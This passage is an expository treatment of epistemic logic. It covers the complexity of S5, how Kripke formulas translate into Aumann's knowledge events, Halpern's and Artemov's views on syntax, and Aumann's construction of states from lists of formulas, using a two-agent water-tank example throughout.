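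Formal proofs also establish facts about every structure at once. For example, ¬k_i(φ ∧ ¬k_i φ) is a theorem. An agent who knew "φ is true and I do not know it" would know φ, and would also know that they did not know φ. By the truth axiom they would then not know φ, which is a contradiction. At level 4 the tank is not full and Bob does not know it, but he could not know this combination of facts with any gauge.

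A formal language also lets a computer answer questions. The simplest is whether a given formula is true at a given state of a finite structure, which computer scientists call model checking. The table for k_Ann k_Bob p already shows the method, which is to start with the shortest part of the formula, mark the states where it is true, and use those marks to evaluate the next part. According to *Completeness and Complexity*, this takes time at most proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the structure. The size is the number of states plus the number of related pairs, so the tank, with 6 states and 10 pairs for each agent, has size 6 + 10 + 10 = 26.

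This estimate assumes that we can quickly look up whether a basic sentence is true in a given state. If the states were chess positions and the basic sentence were "White can win from here", the lookup could take longer than the rest of the calculation.

### How hard it is to test for validity

Validity in S5 is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right answer. A variation on the completeness proof shows this by building states from the parts of the formula φ being tested and their negations, instead of from all formulas. As a result, a satisfiable formula with |φ| symbols is true somewhere in a structure with at most 2^|φ| states, or 1,024 states for ten symbols. A program could therefore in principle test validity by trying every structure up to that size, instead of searching through infinitely many structures, some of them infinite.

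An algorithm can decide whether a formula of the modal language is valid partly because the language is limited in what it can express. Every formula in it can be translated into first-order logic, which has the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". For example, k_i φ at state x becomes "for all states y that agent i considers possible at x, φ is true at y". But no algorithm decides validity for first-order logic as a whole.

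Trying every structure is hopelessly slow, and better methods exist. Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources they require as the input grows. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, that is, in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXPTIME those solvable in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. *Completeness and Complexity* gives these results for S5:

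| Language | Is φ satisfiable? | Is φ valid? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Two or more agents | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents, with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

The class co-NP contains the problems for which a "no" answer is easy to check. If a formula about one agent's knowledge is not valid, it always has a small counterexample.

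If φ is true at s in a structure with one agent, we can discard the states outside the agent's cell at s, since they make no difference. Within the cell, we keep s and, for each part of φ of the form kψ that is false at s, one state where ψ is false. We discard the rest. At most |φ| states remain, and every part of φ keeps its truth value at each of them. A program can guess a structure this small and check it quickly. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) notes that testing satisfiability for one agent is exactly as hard as for propositional logic.

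This shortcut fails with two agents. If we keep a state because Ann considers it possible, we may also have to keep further states that Bob considers possible there, and then more that Ann considers possible at those states. Richard Ladner proved the one-agent result in 1977, and Halpern and Moses proved the result for several agents in 1992.

If common knowledge is added, no algorithm is fast on every input, because some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and an EXPTIME-complete problem is at least as hard as those. For the other two rows the question is open, because nobody has proved that NP or PSPACE contains a problem that can't be solved in polynomial time.

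These classifications concern the worst inputs, and typical ones can be easier. Goranko and Shkatov (2008), in *Tableau-based decision procedure for the multi-agent epistemic logic*, describe an algorithm for S5 with several agents, common knowledge and distributed knowledge (what a group would know if its members pooled their information). The algorithm tries to build a structure in which a given formula is true. Its worst-case running time is exponential, matching the lower bound, but they expect it to be much faster in most cases.

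## How is one definition translated into the other?

In the tank, k_Ann k_Bob p is true at levels 0, 1 and 2, and K_Ann(K_Bob(A)) is the event {0, 1, 2}. To show that such agreement is no accident, we need a way to get from a formula to an event. Given a Kripke structure M, collect the states at which φ is true:

⟦φ⟧ = {s ∈ S : (M, s) ⊨ φ}

This event is the truth set of φ, which some authors call its intension. In the tank, ⟦p⟧ = A. A truth set depends on both the formula and the structure, so p has a different truth set in a tank with a hundred levels.

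### The translation theorem

The truth set comes from the logician's rule, applied at one state after another. There is also a way to reach an event by Aumann's method. Replace each basic sentence by its truth set, each logical symbol by the matching operation on sets, and each k_i by the function K_i that comes from the cells of ∼_i. Write ev(φ) for the result:

- ev(p) = ⟦p⟧
- ev(¬φ) = S − ev(φ)
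- ev(φ ∧ ψ) = ev(φ) ∩ ev(ψ)
- ev(k_i φ) = K_i(ev(φ))

If the relations are equivalence relations, then ev(φ) = ⟦φ⟧ for every formula φ. *A Model for Knowledge* states this theorem and leaves the proof as an exercise. The proof is by induction on how formulas are built. We first check that the equality holds for basic sentences, then show that each rule for making a longer formula preserves it.

1. **Basic sentences.** ev(p) = ⟦p⟧ by definition.
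2. **Negation.** Suppose ev(φ) = ⟦φ⟧. A state is in ⟦¬φ⟧ exactly when φ is not true there, so ⟦¬φ⟧ = S − ⟦φ⟧ = S − ev(φ) = ev(¬φ).
3. **Conjunction.** Suppose the claim holds for φ and ψ. A state is in ⟦φ ∧ ψ⟧ exactly when it is in both ⟦φ⟧ and ⟦ψ⟧, so ⟦φ ∧ ψ⟧ = ev(φ) ∩ ev(ψ) = ev(φ ∧ ψ).
4. **Knowledge.** Suppose ev(φ) = ⟦φ⟧. Then the following are equivalent:
   - s is in ⟦k_i φ⟧.
   - φ is true at every t with s ∼_i t.
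   - Every t in Π_i(s) is in ⟦φ⟧.
   - Π_i(s) ⊆ ⟦φ⟧.
   - s is in K_i(⟦φ⟧), which is K_i(ev(φ)) = ev(k_i φ).

Every formula comes from finitely many uses of the rules, so the claim holds for all of them. The fourth step contains the equation that links the two definitions of knowledge:

⟦k_i φ⟧ = K_i(⟦φ⟧)

Applying Aumann's function to the event where φ is true gives the event where "agent i knows φ" is true. This works because the logician's requirement that φ be true at every state in the agent's cell is the same as Aumann's requirement that the cell lie inside the event where φ is true.

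### A nested formula worked both ways

For example, the formula k_Bob ¬k_Ann k_Bob p means "Bob knows that Ann does not know that Bob knows that the tank is not full". With events, we evaluate it from the inside out.

| Part of the formula | Event expression | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | A | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} |
| k_Bob p | K_Bob(A) | {0, 1, 2, 3} |
| k_Ann k_Bob p | K_Ann(K_Bob(A)) | {0, 1, 2} |
| ¬k_Ann k_Bob p | S − K_Ann(K_Bob(A)) | {3, 4, 5} |
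| k_Bob ¬k_Ann k_Bob p | K_Bob(S − K_Ann(K_Bob(A))) | {4, 5} |

With the truth rule, we pick a level and work inward from the outermost operator. At level 4, Bob considers levels 4 and 5 possible, so the formula is true there if ¬k_Ann k_Bob p is true at both. Bob does not know p at level 4, and Ann considers that level possible when she is at it, so she does not know there that he knows p. At level 5, p is false, so Bob does not know it and Ann cannot know that he does. The formula is therefore true at level 4, and also at level 5, which lies in the same cell of Bob's partition.

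At level 3 Bob considers level 2 possible, and at level 2 Ann knows that Bob knows p, so the formula is false at level 3. It is false at level 2 for the same reason. At levels 0 and 1 Bob knows the exact level, and Ann knows that he knows p, so the formula is false there too. The truth set is {4, 5}, as before.

The expression K_Bob(S − K_Ann(K_Bob(A))) can be translated back into the formula symbol by symbol, but the set {4, 5} cannot, because it is also the truth set of ¬k_Bob p. In this tank, Bob knows that Ann does not know that he knows p exactly when he does not know p. If Ann had no gauge, the two formulas would have different truth sets. She would never know that Bob knows p, and Bob would know this at every level, including those where he knows p.

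### Going back requires a choice

To turn a Kripke structure into an Aumann structure, we replace each relation with its partition and discard π, the rule for basic sentences. In the other direction, the partitions give us the relations, but we have to supply the basic sentences and specify where they are true, because an Aumann structure determines neither.

*A Model for Knowledge* points out that choosing the basic sentences and π is usually easy in practice, because applications tend to come with names for the important events, such as "Alice wins the game", and it is usually clear at which states they hold. If we add π to an Aumann structure and then discard it, we get the same Aumann structure back, whichever π we chose. If we go from a Kripke structure to an Aumann structure and back, we get the same Kripke structure only if we choose the original basic sentences and π.

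Even with a single basic sentence p, there are 64 ways to turn the tank's Aumann structure into a Kripke structure, one for each event that could be the truth set of p. If we make p true at every level, the language can express almost nothing about the tank. Every formula then has S or ∅ as its truth set, because complement, intersection and both agents' functions yield only S or ∅ when applied to those two events.

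If p means "the tank is not full", the language can express everything. Each further layer of knowledge in the following list removes one level:

- ⟦p⟧ = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}
- ⟦k_Bob p⟧ = {0, 1, 2, 3}
- ⟦k_Ann k_Bob p⟧ = {0, 1, 2}
- ⟦k_Bob k_Ann k_Bob p⟧ = {0, 1}
- ⟦k_Ann k_Bob k_Ann k_Bob p⟧ = {0}

"The level is 4" is therefore expressed by p ∧ ¬k_Bob p, "the level is 3" by k_Bob p ∧ ¬k_Ann k_Bob p, and so on. Every event is either empty or a union of single levels, so all 64 events have formulas, even though the only basic sentence is about whether the tank is full.

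### A table of counterparts

In the table, A = ⟦φ⟧ and B = ⟦ψ⟧.

| Formulas | Events |
|---|---|
| φ is true at s | s ∈ A |
| ¬φ | S − A |
| φ ∧ ψ | A ∩ B |
| φ ∨ ψ | A ∪ B |
| φ → ψ | (S − A) ∪ B |
| φ → ψ is valid in the structure | A ⊆ B |
| k_i φ | K_i(A) |
| φ is valid in the structure | A = S |
| φ is a theorem of S5 | A = S in every structure |
| truth axiom, k_i φ → φ | K_i(A) ⊆ A |
| negative introspection, ¬k_i φ → k_i ¬k_i φ | S − K_i(A) ⊆ K_i(S − K_i(A)) |

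The row for theorems must include "in every structure" because the formula p → k_Ann p has S as its truth set in this tank but is not a theorem.

Halpern (1999), in *Set-Theoretic Completeness for Epistemic and Conditional Logic*, gives a recipe for the last two rows that replaces formulas with events, the modal operator with the event operator, and connectives with set operations. The main arrow of an axiom becomes an inclusion because an axiom is true at every state.

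Tautologies and the two rules of inference need no counterparts among the axioms for events. The tautology φ ∨ ¬φ becomes A ∪ (S − A) = S, which is a fact about sets. Modus ponens becomes the fact that if A = S and A ⊆ B, then B = S. Generalization becomes K_i(S) = S, which follows from Aumann's axioms.

### Inclusion and implication

Aumann pointed out that the symbols ⊆ and → are not counterparts in this translation, although they look like it. The first corresponds to "A entails B" and the second to "if A then B", and only the implication can be true at some states and false at others.

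Monotonicity shows what can go wrong. Anyone who replaces both inclusions in "if A ⊆ B, then K_i(A) ⊆ K_i(B)" with arrows gets

(φ → ψ) → (k_i φ → k_i ψ),

which is not valid. Let φ be the tautology p ∨ ¬p and let ψ be p. At level 4, φ → ψ is true because p is true, and Bob knows φ because it is true everywhere. But Bob does not know p. Monotonicity has no such consequence, because ⟦φ⟧ = S is not included in ⟦p⟧ = A, so its condition is not met.

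One way to repair the formula is to replace it with the rule that if φ → ψ is a theorem, then so is k_i φ → k_i ψ. The other is to require that the agent know the implication, which gives the distribution axiom, (k_i φ ∧ k_i(φ → ψ)) → k_i ψ. In the example, Bob at level 4 does not know φ → ψ, since it is false at level 5.

Translated into events, the distribution axiom is

K_i(A) ∩ K_i((S − A) ∪ B) ⊆ K_i(B).

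Monotonicity follows from the distribution axiom, K_i(A) ∩ K_i((S − A) ∪ B) ⊆ K_i(B), together with K_i(S) = S. If A ⊆ B, then (S − A) ∪ B = S, so the left side of the axiom is K_i(A) ∩ S = K_i(A), and therefore K_i(A) ⊆ K_i(B).

The converse does not follow from monotonicity alone, but it does if we also have the rule for intersections, K(A) ∩ K(B) = K(A ∩ B), because A ∩ ((S − A) ∪ B) = A ∩ B. Halpern treats this rule as the closest analogue of distribution and notes that monotonicity alone does not imply it. For example, define K(A) = A if A contains at least five of the tank's six levels, and K(A) = ∅ otherwise. This function is monotone and satisfies the truth axiom. But at level 3, an agent with this K would know "the level is not 0" and "the level is not 1" without knowing their conjunction, because {2, 3, 4, 5} has only four members.

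That agent violates negative introspection. Aumann can assume monotonicity instead of distribution because his other two axioms make up the difference.

### Events without formulas

Every formula has a corresponding event, but the converse is false. Suppose that an empty tank's drain may be open or shut. Level 0 then splits into two states, 0a (open) and 0b (shut), which makes seven states and 2⁷ = 128 events. Neither gauge registers the drain, so {0a, 0b} is a cell of both Ann's and Bob's partitions. The only basic sentence is still p.

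No formula separates 0a from 0b. The truth set of p contains both. If two events each contain both states or neither, so do their complements and their intersection. So does K_i(X) for any event X, because the two states are in the same cell of i's partition. By induction, every truth set contains both states or neither.

Each of the 64 events of that kind has a formula, as the formulas for single levels from the original tank show. The other 64 events contain exactly one of 0a and 0b, and have no formula. One of them is {0a}, the event that the tank is empty with its drain open.

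An agent can know an event that no formula in the language expresses. Suppose that Ann looks at the drain whenever her gauge shows "empty", so that {0a} and {0b} are now separate cells for her. Then K_Ann({0a}) = {0a}, so at 0a she knows that the tank is empty and the drain is open, but the language still has no formula for this event.

To prove this, we can use what logicians call a bisimulation, a relation that matches states under these conditions:

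- Matched states make the same basic sentences true.
- If s is matched with s′, then every state that an agent considers possible at s has a match that the same agent considers possible at s′, and vice versa.

*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* includes the theorem that matched states satisfy the same formulas, even in a language with common knowledge. We match 0a with 0b and every state with itself. Ann considers only 0a possible at 0a and only 0b possible at 0b, and those two match. Bob considers both 0a and 0b possible at each of them. So 0a and 0b satisfy the same formulas.

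The remedy is to add a basic sentence q, "the drain is open". If there are finitely many states, adding enough basic sentences always gives every event a formula. If there are infinitely many, no countable list of basic sentences is enough, because it yields only countably many formulas, while an infinite set has uncountably many subsets.

Because some events correspond to no formula, every theorem of S5 can also be valid in a structure whose relation is not reflexive. In the two-state structure discussed earlier, p is true at both s and t, and the agent considers only t possible at either state, so the relation is not reflexive. Yet every theorem of S5 is valid. If we define K from this relation in the same way as from cells, then K({t}) = {s, t}, which is not inside {t}, so Aumann's truth axiom fails. The logician's truth axiom holds because it covers only the truth sets of formulas, which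 here are ∅ and {s, t}. Aumann's axioms are stronger in this respect because they cover all events, including those that correspond to no formula.

Halpern sketches a language in which every event has a name. It has a symbol for each subset of a fixed, finite set of states. Its statements are equations between descriptions of events, such as K(X) = Y, and combinations of these equations with "not" and "and". Besides the axioms for knowledge, the system has axioms that list the unions and complements of the subsets. Halpern shows that it is sound and complete for that set of states. But the seven-state tank already needs 128 symbols, and none of them means anything in a tank with a hundred levels.

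### Formulas that share an event

The translation also discards distinctions between logically equivalent formulas. Halpern (2015), in *Why Bother With Syntax?*, compares p with (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q). If p is "the tank is not full" and q is "the drain is open", the second formula means "either the tank is not full and the drain is open, or the tank is not full and the drain is not open". The two formulas are equivalent, so they have the same truth set in every structure. But a person might accept the short sentence without recognizing that the long one makes the same claim.

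The standard truth rule also gives k_i p and k_i((p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q)) the same truth set, so having a language is not enough to distinguish them. But p and (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q) are different formulas, so a modified truth rule can treat them differently, as logics of awareness do. No function on events can do this, because the two formulas express the same event and the function would have to return two values for one input.

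The same sentence can correspond to different events for different agents, since one agent may call something "red" that another does not. Halpern notes that a Kripke structure can accommodate this with a separate interpretation π for each agent.

### Is the language worth keeping?

If we use a formula only to obtain its event, we could work with events from the start. Halpern argues in a 1999 paper that computer scientists and logicians should do this more often. His case is strongest when there is one intended structure. In model checking, for example, a program generates a particular structure, and engineers want to know whether that program is correct. They don't need formulas that carry over to other structures.

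His other example is probability theory. Probabilists specify a space of outcomes and prove theorems about its events, and they have established a great deal without a formal language. Typical logics of probability cannot express expectation or variance. Propositional ones also cannot express countable additivity, the principle that the probability of a union of countably many non-overlapping events is the sum of their probabilities, because a formula would need an infinite "or". With sets, an infinite union is as easy to write as a finite one, and the rule about knowing infinitely many events together is just as easy to state.

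The event approach also has axioms and completeness theorems. The result that Aumann's axioms determine a partition is itself a set-theoretic completeness theorem, and Halpern finds the proofs of such theorems simpler than the logician's. They work on whatever set of states is given, whereas the logician first has to build states out of formulas. But they are simpler partly because they establish a different result. The set-theoretic theorem shows that an operator with the right properties comes from a partition, not that every valid formula has a finite proof.

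Individual proofs are often shorter with sets too. Halpern's 2015 paper gives the example that knowing a conjunction is equivalent to knowing both parts. For events, this is the rule for intersections, which follows at once from the definition of K. From the axioms of S5, the proof runs:

1. (φ ∧ ψ) → φ (tautology)
2. k(φ ∧ ψ) → kφ (from 1, by generalization and distribution)
3. k(φ ∧ ψ) → kψ (in the same way)
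4. φ → (ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)) (tautology)
5. kφ → k(ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)) (from 4, by generalization and distribution)
6. (kφ ∧ kψ) → k(φ ∧ ψ) (from 5, by distribution)

Lines 2, 3 and 6 together give the equivalence.

The 2015 paper is mostly a defence of the language, addressed to economists. Halpern acknowledges that he argued "essentially the opposite" in 1999 and adds, "I believe both arguments!" He stresses that a formula, besides allowing finer distinctions, lets us identify corresponding events in different structures. For example, "Ann knows whether the tank is full" is the formula k_Ann p ∨ k_Ann ¬p. With her own gauge, its truth set is S. If we gave her a copy of Bob's, it would be {0, 1, 2, 3}. We could not tell from the two sets alone that both are the event that Ann knows whether the tank is full.

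This matters in game theory, where "agent 1 is rational" is a different event in each structure. Some economists have dealt with the problem by inventing their own language. Halpern cites a 1997 paper by Balkenborg and Winter, whose "epistemic expressions" assign an event to each Aumann structure. They combine these into longer expressions, such as one for "agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows that agent 3 is rational", and prove some results by induction on how an expression is built. Halpern argues that these expressions are effectively formulas. Such induction needs strings of symbols, because a formula like k_Bob ¬k_Ann k_Bob p has shorter parts to start from and an event like {4, 5} does not. The proof of the translation theorem uses the same kind of induction.

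The choice of language also affects how easy the translation is. Halpern discusses work by the economist Yossi Feinberg on when agents' beliefs could all have come from one shared prior probability. For finitely many states, the condition is roughly that no quantity has an expected value that one agent judges positive and another negative. Feinberg's language could not express expectations, so restating the condition in formulas took considerable effort, though it would have been straightforward in a richer language. But a weaker language can be easier to compute with, and can leave out details that do not matter to the problem.

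*Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022) gives a more radical defence of formulas, based on incomplete descriptions. It argues that most sets of formulas describing a situation have no exact model, meaning a single state in a single structure where the only true formulas are those that follow from the description. If we are told only p, that the tank is not full, neither k_Bob p nor its negation follows. But at any state of any structure one of the two is true, so any state we pick adds information we were not given.

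This is a good reason not to identify a description with one structure, but it is less clearly a reason to avoid structures altogether, because a description can pick out many of them. Halpern treats a formula as specifying the set of all pairs of a structure and a state at which the formula is true. The set for p includes pairs where Bob knows p and pairs where he does not, so, like the description, it does not determine whether Bob knows p.

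## Where do the states come from, and must agents know one another's partitions?

At level 1, Ann knows that Bob knows that the tank is not full. We worked this out by applying K_Ann to the event K_Bob(A), which we found from Bob's partition. Ann could hardly reach the same conclusion without knowing what Bob's gauge shows at each level, so the event definition seems to assume that each agent knows the others' partitions. Dekel and Gul (1997), in *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, write that the definition of common knowledge itself requires a state space and partitions that are common knowledge, and they ask what justifies this.

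The assumption that agents know one another's partitions is hard even to state inside the model. Agents know events, which are sets of states, but Bob's partition is a way of dividing up the states, not a set of them. To describe Ann as unsure of Bob's partition, we would need a larger model in which Bob's gauge works differently in different states. But the larger model has partitions too, and we can ask again whether the agents know those.

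### Aumann's early replies

Aumann raised the objection himself in 1976 and replied that assuming agents know one another's partitions loses no generality, because the full description of a state includes "the manner in which information is imparted to the two persons". His *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) gives the argument at more length and calls the conclusion "not an assumption, but a 'theorem', a tautology". If Ann is unsure which states Bob cannot tell apart from s, then s is incompletely described, and we should split it into several states, one for each possibility.

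For example, suppose Bob's gauge may be broken and only Bob can see whether it is. Each level splits into a state where the gauge works and one where it is broken, which makes twelve states. With a working gauge Bob has his old cells, and with a broken one he cannot tell any of the six levels apart. The states where he knows that the tank is not full are therefore levels 0 to 3 with a working gauge. Each of Ann's cells now contains a state where Bob's gauge is broken, so K_Ann(K_Bob(A)) is empty, whereas in the six-state model it was {0, 1, 2}. The model represents Ann's doubt about Bob's gauge as ordinary uncertainty about which state is the actual one, so it needs no new formal tools.

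In 1987 Aumann compared the descriptions of the states to a code book or dictionary, and the partitions to ways of classifying its entries. He added that whether players know one another's partitions affects only how we interpret results, because each player uses only his own partition to decide.

These replies leave two gaps. First, the splitting may never stop. In the twelve-state tank, Bob is certain that Ann cannot see whether his gauge works. If he might doubt this, we have to split the states again, and then ask what Ann thinks about his doubt. Second, complete descriptions of the states are circular. A complete description of level 2 would have to list the states that Bob cannot tell apart from it, including level 3, and a complete description of level 3 would have to list level 2, so we cannot finish either one first.

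By the time of his 1999 paper on interactive epistemology, Aumann no longer thought it was enough to appeal to complete descriptions. That appeal did not explain what the states are, whether anyone could write them down, or where the partitions come from. He now built the states out of sentences.

### States as lists of formulas

The construction starts with the logician's language, with its basic sentences and an operator k_i for each agent. Aumann calls any set of formulas a list, and he defines a state as a list that meets four conditions:

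- It contains every theorem of S5.
- It is logically closed, so if it contains φ and φ → ψ, it also contains ψ.
- It is coherent, so it never contains both φ and ¬φ.
- It is complete, so for every formula φ it contains φ or ¬φ.

These lists are the maximal consistent sets of the completeness proof. In economics, Samet had already constructed states of the world as sets of propositions, including propositions about knowledge. Let Ω be the set of all such lists for a given set of basic sentences and agents.

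The lists avoid the circularity because none of them mentions another state. For example, the list for level 2 of the tank contains k_Bob p and ¬k_Bob k_Ann k_Bob p, which record what Bob knows and does not know at level 2 without mentioning level 3.

The lists also determine the partitions. Agent i's signal at ω is the set of all formulas in ω that begin with k_i, and two states lie in the same cell of i's partition when they give i the same signal. The lists for levels 1 and 2 contain the same formulas beginning with k_Ann, so Ann cannot tell them apart. Bob can, because k_Bob k_Ann k_Bob p is in the list for level 1 but not in the list for level 2.

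### Why the equation for knowledge needs a proof

Each formula φ determines the event E_φ, which contains the states that have φ in their list. Aumann proves that these events behave as they should:

- **Connectives:** E_¬φ = Ω − E_φ, and E_(φ∧ψ) = E_φ ∩ E_ψ.
- **Entailment:** E_φ ⊆ E_ψ exactly when φ → ψ is a theorem.
- **Knowledge:** K_i(E_φ) = E_(k_i φ).

The equations for the connectives follow directly from the four conditions. For example, each state contains exactly one of φ and ¬φ, which gives the equation for "not". Entailment also requires that every consistent list can be extended to a state. If φ → ψ is not a theorem, then φ and ¬ψ are consistent together, so some state contains both and lies in E_φ but outside E_ψ.

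The equation for knowledge is the hard one, because we check its two sides differently. To see whether ω is in E_(k_i φ), we look for the formula k_i φ in ω's own list, whereas for K_i(E_φ) we check that φ is in every list in agent i's cell at ω. In an ordinary Kripke structure, the truth rule for k_i makes the two sides agree by definition, but here we have no such rule and can use only membership in lists.

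One direction is easy. If k_i φ is in ω, it is part of the signal, so it is in every list in the cell. By the truth axiom, φ is in each of those lists too.

For the other direction, suppose that k_i φ is not in ω. As in the completeness proof, we need a list that contains ¬φ, but this one must also have the same signal as ω. So we collect every formula in ω of the form k_i ψ or ¬k_i ψ, and add ¬φ. By positive and negative introspection, agent i knows all the collected formulas, so the argument from the completeness proof shows that the set is consistent and extends to the required state.

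This equation supplies the step missing from the 1987 argument. The formulas in a state determine what agent i knows there, and the partition is derived from those formulas. Aumann's event operator for that partition then yields the same knowledge as the formulas.

### How many states are there?

With one agent and one basic sentence p, Ω has only four states, because p is true or false and the agent either knows which or does not. Longer strings of operators add no further states, because in S5 every formula about a single agent is equivalent to one in which no k appears inside another.

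With two agents, Ω has as many states as there are real numbers, even if p is the only basic sentence. Sergiu Hart, Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet gave a neat proof in 1996 using the phrase "knows whether". Consider these sentences:

1. p.
2. Ann knows whether p.
3. Bob knows whether Ann knows whether p.
4. Ann knows whether Bob knows whether Ann knows whether p.

The sequence is infinite, and any pattern of true and false along it is consistent, so each pattern occurs in at least one state. Different patterns occur in different states. There are as many patterns as real numbers, so there are at least that many states. There cannot be more, because the language has only countably many formulas.

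Moscati (2007), in *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions*, rejects the 1976 and 1987 argument because no finite number of splits would produce a space this large. But an infinite process can have a well-defined result, and Ω is such a result. The more serious doubt is whether Ω leaves anything out.

### Building states level by level

Other constructions build each state as a hierarchy of possibilities, without using formulas. A level-zero description gives the facts. A level-one description adds which facts each agent considers possible. A level-two description adds which level-one descriptions each agent considers possible, and so on. For two agents and a single fact that is true or false, there are 2 descriptions at level zero, 8 at level one and 128 at level two.

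Hierarchies of this kind are best known from the theory of probabilistic beliefs. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that, under suitable technical conditions, an agent's probabilities at all the finite levels determine the agent's probabilities for the sequences as a whole. Moscati attributes the difference between probabilistic beliefs and knowledge to continuity, which probability measures have and the knowledge operator lacks.

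For knowledge, the finite levels can leave open what an agent considers possible. Add a third agent, Dana, and suppose that Ann is unsure how far the chain "Bob knows that Dana knows that Bob knows … p" holds. For every number n, she considers it possible that the chain holds for n steps and then fails. She may or may not also consider it possible that the chain never fails, so that p is common knowledge between Bob and Dana. We can construct a situation for each case, and the two situations agree at every finite level, because an endless chain and a long enough one are the same up to any given finite level.

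We could record the answer in a further level after all the finite ones. But Heifetz and Samet showed in 1998 that however far the levels continue, some models contain differences that appear only at later levels, so no single space of knowledge contains all the others.

Aumann's construction does end, because its formulas are finite. Ann's two situations have the same list, so Ω contains one state for both. Her cell there includes every list compatible with her signal, and one of these has the endless chain. So in Ω Ann considers common knowledge possible, though no formula in her list determines whether she does. Aumann's states are complete relative to a language, and a richer language would split some of them.

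### Knowing an event and "knowing" a partition

If we accept Ω, whether the agents know its partitions depends on what "know" means. Aumann's 1999 paper separates two senses of the word and puts one of them in quotation marks. Agent i knows an event when i is in a state where K_i holds of it. To "know" the operator k_Bob is to understand that k_Bob p means "Bob knows p". Ann can understand this sentence without knowing whether it is true, just as she can understand "it will snow tomorrow". The partitions of Ω follow from the formulas, so "knowing" them requires only understanding the language.

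Moscati complains that Aumann never defines "knowing" formally, which Aumann admits in a footnote. Moscati also objects that strategy depends on what a player knows about another player's knowledge, and that understanding what the words mean is no substitute. The second point is true but does not count against Aumann, because in the passages Moscati quotes, the special sense of "knowing" applies only to operators and partitions, while k_Ann k_Bob p still means that Ann knows that Bob knows p.

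Moscati agrees with Aumann's conclusion but defends it with two properties of the event operator, which he calls Substitutivity (if A = B, then K(A) = K(B)) and Immediacy (at s, the agent knows every event that includes the cell at s). In the tank example, "Bob knows that the tank is not full" and "the level is at most 3" are the same event. At level 1 Ann's cell is {1, 2}, so by Immediacy she knows that the level is at most 3, and by Substitutivity she knows that Bob knows that the tank is not full. The argument uses no premise about what Ann knows of Bob's partition. The same steps work at every depth and in any state space, not only Ω.

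Moscati grants that Substitutivity, a special case of monotonicity, is also unrealistic. His argument shows that the calculation needs no extra premise once we have a model, but it cannot show that the model is right. If the real Ann suspects that Bob's gauge is broken, the six-state tank model still wrongly implies that, at level 1, she knows he knows.

Fukuda (2021), in *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model*, tries to express knowledge of the model within the model. Fukuda represents Bob by a function that assigns each state a record of the events Bob knows there. Ann is certain of this function if she always knows what the current record contains. When knowledge obeys the truth axiom, all the agents can be certain of one another's functions only if they all have the same event operator. In the tank example, Ann is not certain of Bob's function, because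 at level 1 he knows the exact level and she does not know that he does.

This result does not refute Aumann, because the test requires more than he claimed. In 1987 he wrote that a player may well not know which of the other's cells contains the true state, but does know the other's partition. Another observation in Fukuda's paper is closer to that claim. The statement "Bob knows that the tank is not full exactly when the level is at most 3" is true at all six levels, so the corresponding event is S, and K_Ann(S) = S. Ann therefore knows it at every level, as she does any true statement about which cell Bob would have at which level.

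For some purposes the agents need even less. Fukuda considers games in which players can rule out any action that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and repeat this in each smaller game that remains. Common belief in rationality leads to actions that survive this process if players reason logically and are certain of their own strategies and of how their own beliefs arise. They need not be certain of how the other players' beliefs arise.

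### Does a description pick out a model?

The logician Sergei Artemov objects to an earlier step, the choice of a model. In *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic*, he gives the example of a coin that lands heads up, which Alice sees and Bob does not. Students usually draw two states, heads and tails, which Alice can tell apart and Bob cannot. In that model, Alice knows that Bob does not know the coin landed heads, and Bob knows that Alice knows how it landed. Neither follows from the description, which leaves open what the two know about each other.

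The tank example has the same problem. "The level is 1, Ann's gauge shows 'low', and Bob's gauge works" is true in both the six-state and twelve-state versions, but "Ann knows that Bob knows the tank is not full" is true in only one of them.

An exact model of a description is a state where nothing is true beyond what follows from the description. Artemov proves that a consistent description has an exact model if and only if it settles every formula. We have already seen that a description with an unsettled formula has no exact model. Conversely, if a consistent description settles every formula, its consequences form one of the lists in Ω, and that state is an exact model. If p is the only basic sentence, "p is common knowledge" has an exact model, but "Ann and Bob both know p" does not, because it doesn't settle whether Bob knows that Ann knows p.

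The muddy children puzzle also passes the test. Some of n children have muddy foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. The usual structure has 2ⁿ states, one for each way the mud could be distributed. Artemov shows that this structure is exact if the description specifies who is muddy and includes, as common knowledge, that each child knows whether the others are muddy but not whether they are muddy themselves. In one variant, the father announces that exactly k children are muddy, and we aren't told whether the children already knew if they were muddy themselves. This variant has no exact model, but we can still solve it, because a child who sees k muddy foreheads must be clean and one who sees k − 1 must be muddy.

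Aumann's best answer to Artemov is that we can use Ω without choosing one way to complete an incomplete description. The description corresponds to an event in Ω, the set of all states whose lists contain it, and we can ask what holds throughout that event. Artemov replies that a space with as many states as there are real numbers is too large for anyone to know. Even finite models can be unmanageable. Four poker hands can be dealt in more than 10²⁴ ways, and players reason from the rules of the game, not from a list of the deals. One could reply for Aumann that "knowing" Ω only requires understanding a language and a few axioms. But this defence relies on a short description in sentences, which is what Artemov recommends working from.

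Hardly anyone who applies the theory works with all of Ω. Economists use small structures like the tank, which we can find inside Ω by taking the list of formulas true at each level. This gives six different lists. In Ω, Ann's cell at the list for level 1 contains only the lists for levels 1 and 2, because any other list contains a formula that is false at both levels, and at level 1 Ann knows it is false. The same argument works for Ann's other cells and for Bob's. At each of the six states, then, both agents rule out every state outside the six, so it is common knowledge that the actual state is one of them.

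Choosing the six-state model of the tank therefore means assuming that the workings of both gauges are common knowledge. Aumann is right that the partitions of Ω need no such assumption, because they follow from the meaning of the formulas. But a smaller model introduces one, as Artemov points out, and the assumption can be false.

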